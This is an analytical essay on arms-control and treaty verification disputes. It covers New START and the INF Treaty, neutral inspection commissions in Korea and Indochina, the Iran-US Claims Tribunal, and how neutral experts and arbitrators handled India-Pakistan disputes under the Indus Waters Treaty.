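New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could inspect the other's bases. The Bilateral Consultative Commission could consider new kinds of weapons and agree on technical changes to the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment. The commission worked quietly for a decade, and as late as 2021 the American government said it had found Russia in compliance every year.

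The two governments largely agreed on the facts of the breakdown. Inspections stopped in early 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022, but in August Russia refused an American inspection and exempted all its sites from inspection, using a clause in the protocol meant for exceptional cases. It cited the pandemic, as well as the flight bans and visa rules that Western governments had imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine. It argued that Russian inspectors could no longer easily reach the United States, while Americans could still reach Russia.

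Joint commissions are good at solving practical problems like flight routes and visas. But Russia refused to convene the commission within the treaty's time limit, as NATO governments complained in February 2023, and the United States could not make Russia attend. The commission also never resolved an older Russian complaint that the United States had improperly removed a significant number of weapons from the count by claiming to have converted them.

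On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said the United States was trying to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia while expecting to inspect its nuclear sites, and that any return would have to take account of British and French weapons. Russian officials were also angry that Ukraine had attacked bomber bases with Western help. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its half-yearly data in March, and in June it stopped reporting its missile movements and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments still said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons.

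In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States did not agree, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when China was expanding its arsenal. Russia replied that neither side now had any legal or political obligation under New START. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov softened this position on 12 February, saying Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

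*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. If there was such a deal, it did not lead to talks. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* that there was no dialogue. On 28 September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

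Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In December, however, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations in any format. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, have no treaty limiting their long-range weapons and no commission for raising complaints about them.

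### Does political commitment decide?

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain the results.

| Case | Did the sides agree on the facts? | Did the accuser share its evidence? | Was the text clear? | Did both want to keep the treaty? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krasnoyarsk | On the radar's position, but not its purpose | Yes | Mostly | Yes, strongly by 1989 | The Soviets agreed to dismantle it |
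| RS-24 | Yes | Not needed | Yes, and it counted against Russia | Apparently | The commission accommodated the missile |
| 9M729 | No | Only in part | Yes on the ban, vague on how to establish range | Both said so | The treaty ended |
| New START | Yes, on the missing inspections | Not needed | Yes on inspections, disputed on suspension | The limits, but not the inspections | Suspension, then expiry |

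Krasnoyarsk is the best evidence for Podvig and Woolf. The Soviet answer changed once Gorbachev wanted START, although the radar's position and the treaty's wording had stayed the same for six years. The RS-24 also supports them, since the two governments found a way around a clear text. New START, which they did not study, fits too. Nobody doubted that the inspections had stopped, and a commission existed to restart them, but neither fact helped after Russia decided that it could not separate arms control from the war.

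However, commitment is difficult to measure except by looking at what happened. Washington and Moscow both insisted throughout the 9M729 dispute that they supported the INF Treaty. If the treaty's collapse is taken as proof that they were insincere, the theory becomes impossible to refute. Podvig and Woolf offer some independent signs of weak commitment, such as Trump's scepticism and the reservations Russia had expressed about the treaty in earlier years, but Stefanovich objects that abandoning the treaty was never official Russian policy. "Commitment to arms control" also seems too broad a category, because from 2023 both governments were willing to keep New START's limits without the means of checking them.

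Commitment also doesn't explain which side gives way. In the late 1980s both sides wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty and both had a complaint about radars, but only the Soviets took one down. The Americans had the clearer case and the stronger bargaining position. Podvig and Woolf accept that the strength of the public evidence helped persuade Moscow, and without it Gorbachev might have had to offer only a freeze. Commitment probably determined whether the two sides settled, while the evidence and the text had more influence on the terms. In the RS-24 case, both sides kept the treaty but gave up one of its rules, which shows the risk of relying on goodwill alone.

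All four cases also arose from Russian or Soviet conduct. Podvig and Woolf believe that their conclusions would hold for complaints against the United States, but they did not examine any such complaints in detail.

### A neutral fact-finder for the 9M729

The central factual question in the INF dispute, whether Russia had flown the same missile from both launchers, was narrow enough for an outside expert to investigate. The expert could have examined American tracking data, Russian test records or the missile itself. According to the Russian side, the United States withheld its best evidence even in private talks. Russia would not discuss the long flights. An expert could have estimated the missile's range by measuring its fuel tank and engine, but at a display for foreign military attachés in January 2019, Russia showed the canister rather than the missile.

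Being neutral would not have filled these gaps, as a recent accusation against China illustrates. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the international organisation that monitors nuclear explosions, confirmed that its sensors had picked up two very small seismic events that day. They were far below the size at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and he said the data could not establish their cause. On-site inspections might have done so, but the test-ban treaty that provides for them has not entered into force.

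A neutral commission on the 9M729 could still have used the test coordinates that Russia already had to ask it to account for each flight, and then published the answer or the lack of one. The INF Treaty gave nobody the power to do this, and unless the parties had agreed in advance to treat silence as a breach, the commission could only have recorded Russia's silence. To go further, it would have needed the American data, or some way of checking them without holding them. Washington was prepared to show evidence to some of its allies, but it would have been much harder to find people whom it trusted as much and whom Moscow would also accept as neutral.

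By 2019 a finding on the Russian missile would probably have changed nothing. Coats believed that Russia wanted to escape the treaty's limits, and Trump also objected that China was not a party to the treaty, which no report on a Russian missile could have addressed. NATO governments already supported the American conclusion, and a report in Russia's favour would have had little influence in Washington if it did not draw on the secret evidence.

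The chances were better between 2013 and late 2016, when Russia had apparently not yet deployed the missile and the Obama administration wanted to save the treaty. A commission that also examined the target missiles, drones and Mk-41 launchers would have given Moscow a reason to participate, and a cautiously worded report might have let it withdraw the missile without the confession the Americans demanded. This is speculative. It assumes that Russia was willing to give up a weapon it had spent years developing, and that the United States would have opened its files to outsiders during the three years it did not bring the complaint to the treaty's own commission.

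## Commissions made up of neutral states

The United States and Russia would have had to find outsiders acceptable to both to judge the dispute over the 9M729 missile. Negotiators ending the wars in Korea and Indochina in the 1950s faced the same difficulty, and they asked states to serve as the neutrals. How they chose those states largely determined what the commissions could do when their members disagreed.

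| Body | Who chose the members | Members | If they split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, Korea, 1953 | Each side in the war named two states | Sweden and Switzerland; Poland and Czechoslovakia | No decision, or two reports |
| International Control Commission, Vietnam, 1954 | The governments at the Geneva peace conference | Canada and Poland, with India in the chair | A majority decided most questions |
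| International Commission of Control and Supervision, Vietnam, 1973 | The parties to the Paris peace agreement | Canada and Indonesia; Hungary and Poland | No joint finding |
| Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1981 | Each government names three people, and those six or an outside authority choose three more | Nine arbitrators | A majority makes a binding award |

Smaller bodies also use outside members, such as the neutral experts under the Indus Waters Treaty and the one independent member on the advisory board of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

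### Arms inspection in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War without a peace treaty. The American-led United Nations Command, which had fought for South Korea, signed for one side, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders signed for the other. The two sides created a joint Military Armistice Commission, with five officers from each side and no chairman. They added the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch for rearmament.

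The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified, although both were Soviet allies, and Sweden also qualified, although it had sent a field hospital to help the South.

Each side could rotate up to 35,000 troops a month into its half of Korea, man for man. It could replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition only one for one, with items of the same type and effectiveness. Troops and equipment had to pass through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. The UN Command had wanted inspectors to be free to go anywhere in Korea, but the Communist side refused.

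The commission had twenty inspection teams of four officers, two from each pair of countries. Ten teams were stationed at the ports of entry, and ten waited at Panmunjom, on the line between the two armies, ready to investigate alleged violations elsewhere. *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson, 2009) reconstructs their work from minutes and delegates' memoirs. A former Swiss delegate calculated that more than 99% of Korea's land border and coastline lay outside the teams' control. The northern ports of entry did not include Pyongyang's airport, the main harbour at Namp'o or most of the border stations.

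Officers posted to the North called themselves "supervised supervisors". At the railway stations there, the teams had to announce an inspection up to two hours ahead. They usually found the station empty, though the head of the Swiss delegation reported hearing heavy traffic before and after inspections. At Manp'o, trains from China went through a long tunnel before they reached the inspectors, and crews could reload them inside it.

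The teams saw more in the South at first, but 80 tons of goods arrived every day at the port of Pusan alone, so the inspectors could only make random checks. The UN Command believed that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were spying on its troops, and from April 1954 it imposed restrictions like those in the North. By early 1956 an inspection of a southern harbour could consist of a flight in a helicopter with covered windows. An American officer opened the door slightly when the helicopter was over the wharf, the inspectors looked out, and he closed it again.

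The two sides' reporting was just as uneven. The UN Command said it had submitted 1,969 reports on combat material by June 1955, while the other side had submitted 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. Swedish delegates had complained that the UN Command was also careless with its reports, and Jonsson cites a South Korean scholar's view that both sides thoroughly neglected the arms clause.

### Two votes against two

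In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Ŭiju, near the Chinese border. It had intelligence that North Korea had brought in jet fighters in crates after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members resisted, and the team arrived three days after the request. The Swedes and Swiss saw camouflaged jets and asked for the airfield's logs to find out when the jets had arrived. The North Koreans said the logs were secret. The Poles and Czechoslovaks had asked only about crates, and the airfield's commander said that nothing had arrived since the armistice.

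The team stayed nearly two weeks. The Czechoslovak members then proposed jointly reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss refused to sign without seeing the logs, and the commission sent no report. A fifth, independent member could have broken the tie, but would not have known when the aircraft arrived either. At most, that member could have cast the deciding vote for a finding that North Korea had withheld the evidence.

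Between November 1953 and February 1954, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations blocked six more American requests for inspections in the North. Major General Paul Mohn of Sweden asked them whether a side now had to admit a violation before anyone could investigate it. The Swedish delegation also tended to support the side that had nominated it. In November 1956, Sweden and Switzerland voted against sending a team that North Korea wanted to establish whether a South Korean aircraft it had shot down was armed. According to a former adviser to the UN Command, mobile teams went to the North ten times before inspections ended but never produced an agreed result.

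The four delegations could agree on comparisons of the figures the two sides had supplied, which they submitted in joint monthly reports from September 1954. Later reports said that the evaluation had found no violation, but this meant only that the figures added up.

### The end of the inspections

Sweden and Switzerland soon wanted to leave the commission. In April 1954 the Swiss government, with Swedish agreement, asked the United States and China whether it could be dissolved. The Americans were in favour, but Zhou Enlai, the Chinese foreign minister, opposed the idea and called the commission "an island of contacts in a sea without contacts".

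On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the inspection clauses in the South. The commission withdrew its teams from both North and South, and by 12 June they were all at Panmunjom. The U.S. Department of State's *164. Editorial Note* quotes the UN Command as calling the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had failed to observe. North Korea replied that the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement. The armistice gave nobody the power to decide which side was right.

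A year later, on 21 June 1957, the UN Command suspended the arms clause until the two sides were in military balance again and the North had shown by its actions that it would comply. By February 1958 American troops were parading nuclear-capable rockets and artillery in South Korea. The UN commander had been pressing Washington to cancel the clause since January 1955, so the North's violations, though probably real, were also a convenient reason to suspend it. Jonsson notes that officials in Washington struggled to prove the violations well enough to justify the suspension. A commission able to make findings might have confirmed the violations or found the evidence insufficient.

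The North asked the commission to condemn the new weapons. The Czechoslovak and Polish members wanted to, but the Swedish and Swiss members said it was outside their mandate. After that, the weekly meetings lasted two to four minutes.

Some delegates thought their presence still mattered. Colonel Tore Wigforss, who led the Swedish delegation in 1957, argued that an aggressor would hesitate to attack through an area where a neutral commission was present. North Korean and Chinese officers privately told his successor that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. The commission may have had some calming effect, but the armies on both sides, particularly the American troops, seem a more likely reason the armistice held.

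Czechoslovakia's membership ended when the country split up, because North Korea would not accept the Czech Republic as its successor, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. North Korea expelled the Polish delegation in 1995. Five Swedish and five Swiss officers remain, and two Poles visit about twice a year. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*, they inspect units in the South, observe exercises and investigate incidents, but have no contact with the North.

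The UN Command, one of the original parties to the armistice, now does much of the judging. After a North Korean mine exploded on the southern side of the DMZ in September 2026, it investigated with the South Korean military and declared a violation of the armistice (Park, 2026, *UN Command says DMZ blast involving North Korean mine violated armistice*). Switzerland's standing in Pyongyang is uncertain. In November, Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said she would urge the country to consider expelling the newly opened Swiss diplomatic office in response to Swiss sanctions on a children's camp that had hosted Russian students (Park, 2026, *North Korea threatens to expel Swiss diplomatic mission following sanctions*).

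### India's deciding vote in Indochina

The Geneva conference of 1954 ended France's war in Indochina and divided Vietnam into two zones. It also set up control commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Each had three members: Canada from the Western bloc, Poland from the Communist bloc, and India, which belonged to neither. Gadkar Wilcox credits the Indian diplomat Krishna Menon with securing the chair for India.

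A majority could decide most questions, but the commissioners had to be unanimous on violations that might restart the fighting. If they disagreed, they sent majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the conference, so Poland could dissent from a conclusion without suppressing it.

The commission in Vietnam worked best in its first year. It supervised the French withdrawal and the handover of power in both zones, according to Legion Magazine, a Canadian publication. It also oversaw the movement of civilians who wanted to live in the other zone. The authorities had expected tens of thousands at most, Słowiak writes, but hundreds of thousands went south. Both sides had agreed to these transfers and could see whether they were happening.

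Looking for weapons was harder. The commission had teams at fixed points, as in Korea, and mobile teams to patrol between them, but the mobile teams never got permission to work as planned. In April 1962 the commission protested to both Hanoi and Saigon about their failure to cooperate with inspections for war material.

The commission nevertheless issued a special report on 2 June 1962, with India and Canada in the majority. They found that North Vietnam had sent men and arms to support attacks in the South, and that South Vietnam had broken the limits on foreign military aid and entered into what amounted to an alliance with the United States. Poland dissented, and India published a rebuttal. The U.S. Department of State's *208. Editorial Note* lists the dissent and the rebuttal among the papers released with the report. In February 1965 India instead joined Poland in reporting on American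 air raids against the North, and Canada dissented.

India's vote could thus break a tie, which no member's vote could do in Korea, and India voted against each side at different times. Its votes had little effect on the war. The commission had no executive power, and it reported to Britain and the Soviet Union, which had co-chaired the Geneva conference and supported opposite sides. The 1962 findings also came almost eight years after the ceasefire, when both Vietnamese governments were already committed to fighting. The commission stayed until January 1973.

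The parties to the Paris agreement of that year replaced it with a commission of four members, two from each bloc, which could issue a joint report only if all four agreed. The parties had seen what an independent chairman could do and chose not to have one, which suggests they may have preferred a body that could not rule against them.

### Money claims between Iran and the United States

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has operated through more than four decades of hostility between the two countries. They created it in January 1981 as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It hears claims by Americans against Iran, claims by Iranians against the United States, and certain disputes between the two governments.

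Iran and the United States each appoint three of the nine members of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Those six choose the other three, who come from other countries. If they cannot agree, an appointing authority chooses, and the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration can designate that authority if the governments have not. Most cases go to chambers of three, each with one Iranian appointee, one American appointee and one third-country member. A claimant needs two votes, so the third-country member usually has the deciding vote.

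The settlement put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into a security account to pay awards, so Americans who won did not have to collect from Iran themselves. Iran had to replenish the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans filed roughly 4,700 private claims, nearly all now resolved, and won more than $2.5 billion. The website of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal lists 272 cases under awards on agreed terms, which record settlements between the parties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs Iran*, Iran paid a lump sum of $105 million in 1990 to clear the small claims and some American government loans. Of this, $50 million went to the small claims.

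These claims were easier to settle than a dispute over weapons. The events were over, and the evidence consisted largely of contracts, invoices and bank records that claimants were eager to produce. A tribunal can also award part of a claim, whereas it would struggle to rule that a jet fighter is partly illegal. A wrong award costs the loser a known sum but does not weaken its defences. Unlike most creditors, the United States also already held the other side's assets when the two governments made their agreement.

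The tribunal's weaker results support this explanation. In a filing published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), the United States complained that Iran had not replenished the security account since late 1992, even after an earlier ruling. Collecting awards depended more on the money already in the account than on obedience to the tribunal.

The slowest cases have been between the governments, above all Iran's claims over American arms it bought before the 1979 revolution and never received. In January 2016 the two governments settled one of these claims by negotiation. The United States returned $400 million from a trust account for military purchases and paid $1.3 billion in interest. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) notes that some critics thought the payment looked like ransom, because Iran released American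 prisoners at about the same time.

### Whether a mediator should be neutral

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator with a stake in the dispute can be better than a neutral one at the important task of warning a government that its opponent will fight unless the government makes a concession. People often assume that neutral mediators work best.

An invented example follows the logic of his model. State A can concede, which is worth 60 points to it, or hold firm, which is worth 100 if state B backs down and 20 if B fights. A believes there is a 60% chance that B will back down, so holding firm is worth 68 on average (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20). A therefore holds firm and accepts a 40% risk of war.

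Now a mediator studies B and judges its resolve correctly 80% of the time. Over 100 such disputes the results would be as follows.

| | B would back down | B would fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator judges B weak | 48 | 8 |
| Mediator judges B resolute | 12 | 32 |

If the mediator reports honestly and A believes it, A does better. A can expect about 89 points from holding firm when it hears that B is weak, but only 42 when it hears that B is resolute, so in that case it concedes. War breaks out in 8 disputes instead of 40.

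But a mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to lie. Even when B looks weak, there is a one-in-seven chance that B will fight if A holds firm, and telling A that B is resolute removes that risk. The mediator will therefore always give the same warning, and A, knowing this, will ignore it. A mediator who shares A's interests prefers 89 points to 60 and so has no reason to exaggerate, which means A can believe the warning. But A can't rely on a mediator who puts A's victory above almost everything else, because that mediator would urge A to hold firm even against a resolute opponent.

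Kydd illustrates this with two crises. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe him, and Britain fought. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to accept terms over Kosovo. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so its warning of a NATO ground invasion was credible. The comparison is only suggestive, because NATO had already been bombing Serbia for more than two months, which gave Milosevic other reasons to settle.

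One reply to Kydd is that a standing commission, unlike the mediator in his model, handles more than one dispute and so has a reputation to protect. If it gives false warnings in one case, it will find it harder to persuade anyone in the next. In a 2006 article on trust-building, Kydd also found a stronger case for unbiased mediators when they must assure each side that the other can be trusted. In his original model, mediation can sometimes make war more likely. If A was already prepared to make a large concession, an honest report that B looks weak can encourage A to demand more.

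The argument also concerns statements that the listener cannot check. At Ŭiju, the airfield's logs could have shown when the jets arrived, whichever country's officer read them out. Bias matters less to a compliance finding when both sides can examine the evidence behind it. When they cannot, Kydd's reasoning suggests that a commission's partisan members can help by persuading the side they favor. Poland and Czechoslovakia were better placed than Sweden or Switzerland to convince North Korea that it would lose the arms clause if it obstructed inspections, though their votes suggest that they seldom used that influence to restrain it.

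## Neutral experts and arbitrators for technical questions

The commissions in Korea and Indochina handled every complaint with the same few members, whereas the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 assigns each type of complaint to a different decision-maker. India and Pakistan signed the treaty after long talks brokered by the World Bank. It gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and gives Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. The western rivers pass through Indian-held territory first, and India may build "run-of-river" hydroelectric plants there, which use the flow as it comes and store very little water.

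Pakistan fears that a dam with too much storage, or with gates set too low, would let India hold back water in the sowing season or release it in a flood. India wants low outlets because Himalayan rivers carry so much silt that a reservoir without them soon fills up. Most disputes between the two governments have been about the few parts of a dam that matter to both.

### From question to difference to dispute

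The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), a legal analysis sympathetic to India, describes the three categories in Article IX as clear-cut. The table shows how each works.

| Category | Who decides | Who appoints them | What binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country | Each government | Only what both commissioners accept |
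| Difference | A neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer | The two governments together or, if they fail to agree, the World Bank after consulting both | The decision, on that particular matter, including on any later court |
| Dispute | A court of arbitration with seven members | Each government names two. The other three are a chairman, an engineer and a lawyer, and outside office-holders choose them if the governments cannot agree | The award, for that dispute |

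Every complaint in this joint commission starts as a "question" and becomes a "difference" if the commissioners cannot agree. An annex lists 23 technical subjects, including whether a plant's design meets the treaty's criteria, and either commissioner can ask for an expert on any of them. A difference becomes a "dispute" if it falls outside the list or if the expert considers it unsuitable for an expert. The governments then try to negotiate before either can call for a court.

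The treaty left one gap, which is that no higher body can choose between the expert and a court of arbitration. If the parties disagree about whether a difference is on the list, the expert decides, but a court of arbitration also decides whether it has the power to hear a case.

This made little difference for decades. The commissioners had met 108 times by March 2013, and according to ASIL Insights (2025), no complaint led to a ruling from outside the commission until 2007.

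### The Baglihar dam

Baglihar is a 450-megawatt Indian plant on the Chenab. The commissioners, then senior officials and then the heads of the two governments failed to agree on its design. In January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank for a neutral expert, and in May the bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. Water Power Magazine reports that he held five rounds of talks with both sides and visited the site with them. He also showed their experts a draft in November 2006, according to Dawn, so each side could challenge his figures before they became final.

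The largest numerical disagreement was over pondage, the water a plant may store to follow daily and weekly changes in demand for electricity. The treaty limits pondage to twice the storage the plant needs to generate power from the river's lowest average flow. To find that flow, engineers average the river's flow for each ten-day period of the year, using up to 25 years of records, and take the lowest of these averages.

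The second stage depends on when the plant runs. On a river whose lowest average flow is 100 cubic metres a second, a plant running evenly all day needs no storage. A plant that uses the whole day's water in 12 hours has to store the flow of the other 12, or 4.32 million cubic metres (100 × 12 × 3,600), and the limit is twice that, 8.64 million. If it uses the water in 6 hours, it has to store 18 hours of flow, and the limit rises to 12.96 million. The treaty does not specify which pattern to assume, which helps explain why the two governments got such different answers from one formula.

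The Embassy of India, Washington's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* lists Pakistan's objections, and Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project* goes through the rulings of 12 February 2007.

| Point | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pondage | 37.5 million cubic metres | 6.22 million | 32.56 million |
| Freeboard, the height of the crest above the full water level | 4.5 m | Too high | 3 m, which lowered the crest from 844.5 m to 843 m above sea level |
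| Power intake, where water enters the tunnels to the turbines | 818 m above sea level | Too low | 821 m |
| Largest flood the dam must survive | 16,500 cubic metres a second | Too high | India's figure |
| Gates on the spillway, which carries off floodwater | Gates | No gates | Gates |
| Five low-level outlets | For floods and silt | Set too low | India's design |

Kashmir Life's *Baglihar* counted three determinations for each side, but this count overstates Pakistan's success. On pondage, Lafitte moved only about 16% of the way from India's figure to Pakistan's. An American diplomatic cable published by Dawn quotes India as saying that his changes all arose from calculations and not from the treaty's basic principles. That was a fair description, since Pakistan won changes to the dam's dimensions but not to the kind of dam India could build.

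The low outlets at Baglihar mattered more than the pondage. In *Outlets, Spillways and Power Intakes*, a presentation given as counsel for Pakistan, Webb (2024) calculated that the lowest outlet gives India control over about 209 million cubic metres of water, more than six times the pondage Lafitte allowed.

Both governments complied. India accepted the changes and opened the plant in 2008. Pakistan then complained about how India had first filled the reservoir, and the commissioners settled that between themselves in 2010. But Pakistan never accepted Lafitte's reasoning. He had justified the gates partly by noting that 89% of comparable spillways worldwide have them, and the outlets by pointing to international practice and the "state of the art". An engineer would naturally judge a design this way, but Lafitte was also deciding, in India's favour, the legal question of whether a treaty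 from 1960 permits whatever good engineers now do.

### The Kishenganga arbitration

Pakistan took its next case, over India's Kishenganga plant, to a court of arbitration. The plant diverts water from a Jhelum tributary that Pakistanis call the Neelum through a long tunnel and returns it to the basin by another route. Pakistan was building its own plant downstream on the same tributary. It asked the court whether India could divert the water at all, and whether India could flush out silt by lowering a reservoir below its "dead storage" level, the level beneath which a plant does not normally draw water.

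India objected that flushing was a technical matter for an expert. The judges replied that neither commissioner had requested an expert, so they were free to hear the matter themselves. The ruling gave a government that wanted a court good reason to avoid asking for an expert first.

In February 2013 the judges allowed the diversion but required India to leave some water in the river. They also prohibited flushing below the dead storage level except in an unforeseen emergency, and later confirmed that this was a general rule. In the final award, which India's Ministry of Water Resources dates to 20 December 2013, they set the minimum flow below the dam at 9 cubic metres a second. When the river carries less than that, India must let all of it through. Either side could ask for a review seven years after the diversion began.

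The treaty set no minimum flow, so the judges had to choose one. Measurement alone could not settle the figure, because they had to weigh India's right to generate power against the condition of the river and Pakistan's needs downstream. Now that the minimum is set at 9 cubic metres per second, anyone with a reliable gauge below the dam can check whether India is releasing that much.

The flushing ban gave Pakistan much of what it had lost at Baglihar. The commissioners discussed the two rulings in March 2013, and the record is quoted in slides from a later hearing, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Pakistan's commissioner called the flushing decision conclusive for all future run-of-river plants and said Lafitte's interpretation of the treaty was not valid. India's commissioner said the treaty's provisions governed pondage, regardless of Pakistan's view of Lafitte.

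By then, each government knew which forum suited it. An expert's decision is binding only for the plant in dispute, but judges can set rules for all of India's future plants. Experts also tend to ask what competent designers would do, and India, as the builder, usually has a good case on that question.

### Two proceedings on the same dams

The next dispute was over the design of Kishenganga itself and of Ratle, a larger Indian plant on the Chenab. The issues were familiar, such as pondage, outlets, spillways, intakes and, at Ratle, freeboard. Pakistan asked for a neutral expert in 2015, then dropped that request and asked for a court of arbitration on 19 August 2016.

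Pakistan changed its description of the complaint, although the dams had not changed. In its request, reproduced in part in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement* (Ziegler, 2026), Pakistan accused India of violating "specific restrictions" and of trying to gain the ability to "control and manipulate flows". An engineer can judge whether Ratle's intake is as high as sound design allows, but the answer may depend on the legal question of whether "sound" means today's best practice or something stricter. Pakistan had a legitimate reason to ask that question, because Lafitte had shown how much depended on the meaning of such words, but asking it was also a way to leave a forum where Pakistan expected to lose.

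India asked for a neutral expert on the same designs. In December 2016 the World Bank, fearing contradictory rulings, paused both requests. *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960* (2022), published by a Pakistani research institute, argued that the pause had lasted almost six years and done Pakistan irreparable damage. The claim had some basis, since India finished Kishenganga during the pause.

In October 2022 the bank stopped trying to choose between the two proceedings and let both start. It appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer and, according to The Week (2025), president of the International Commission on Large Dams, as the neutral expert. India refused to recognise the court or name the two members it was entitled to choose, so the court had five members. In July 2023 they ruled unanimously that they could hear the case. Pakistan argued that Lino lacked the power to decide the points India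 had put to him, but it kept attending his proceedings. Lino rejected Pakistan's argument in January 2025. The Permanent Court of Arbitration provided the staff for both proceedings.

Lino could do little about the construction. Pakistan asked him to seek a promise that India would not pour concrete up to the crest of Ratle's spillway until he had visited again. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) records his reply in April 2025 that his powers covered the proceedings but not the building site. He added that India might finish the spillway and intakes before he ruled and then have to modify them. He was reassured by a December 2024 letter in which India acknowledged that his final decision would bind it.

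### Abeyance

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. It then asked Lino to suspend the case, which India had started. He refused in June, because agreeing would have let one party decide when proceedings stop and resume. India withdrew, and in November Lino held a week of meetings in Vienna with only Pakistan present.

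The court also continued, ruling on 27 June 2025 that India's announcement did not affect its power to hear the case. In its award of 8 August 2025, it told India to "let flow" the western rivers, with only the exceptions the treaty allows, according to Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award saying India must ‘let flow’ waters*. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* adds that those exceptions depend on the treaty's terms, not on India's preferred "ideal" or "best practices" standards. This comes close to rejecting the approach Lafitte took 18 years earlier. In May 2026 the court also ruled on how much pondage a plant may have, again largely in Pakistan's favour.

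They ruled on abeyance itself on 31 August 2026. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) summarises their reasons. They found that the treaty stays in force until both countries agree otherwise. Sponsoring terrorism, even if India could prove it, would not be a material breach of a treaty about water. Population growth, climate change and better dam technology did not meet the strict legal test for a change of circumstances. Nor could India defend abeyance as a countermeasure, partly because it disabled the procedures for settling disputes. India ignored the ruling, but the arbitrators had the authority to assess its argument, which nobody had when the UN Command made a similar one in Korea.

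The judges also issued interim orders, which Lino could not do. They prohibited India from concreting Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after his decision, and ordered it to report changes to the construction schedule. They reasoned that removing reinforced concrete later would be extremely difficult and costly. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) report in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that Lino's decision is expected in July 2027, almost eleven years after Pakistan requested a court.

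India rejected the award the same day and said the treaty remained in abeyance. In October, Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described its terms as unchanged. The abeyance has had less practical effect than the term suggests. Vatsa writes in *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) that India now has more freedom to work on its western-river projects, but that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away.

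The quarrel over forums does not fully explain this. India gave terrorism as its main reason, and no sorting rule would have prevented the Pahalgam attack. But India was already boycotting the court, one of the two outside bodies, before 2025, and in January 2023, three months after the two proceedings began, it formally asked to renegotiate the treaty.

### Which questions suit an expert

The Indus cases suggest that an expert's ruling is most likely to hold when the parties trust the same measurements, the text contains a numerical standard, and the losing party need only make a limited correction. The table compares the main rulings against these conditions.

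| Issue | Shared measurements? | Number in the text? | Limited correction? | Decided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baglihar's pondage | Yes, river-flow records | Yes, but with the running pattern left open | Yes, about 13% less storage | Expert |
| Baglihar's gates and outlets | Partly, from practice elsewhere | No | Yes, one dam | Expert |
| Kishenganga's minimum flow | Partly, since the river's needs were uncertain | No, so the judges set one | Yes, one release | Court |
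| Flushing below dead storage | Not the main issue | No | No, it covers future plants | Court |
| Abeyance | Irrelevant | No | No, the whole treaty was at stake | Court |

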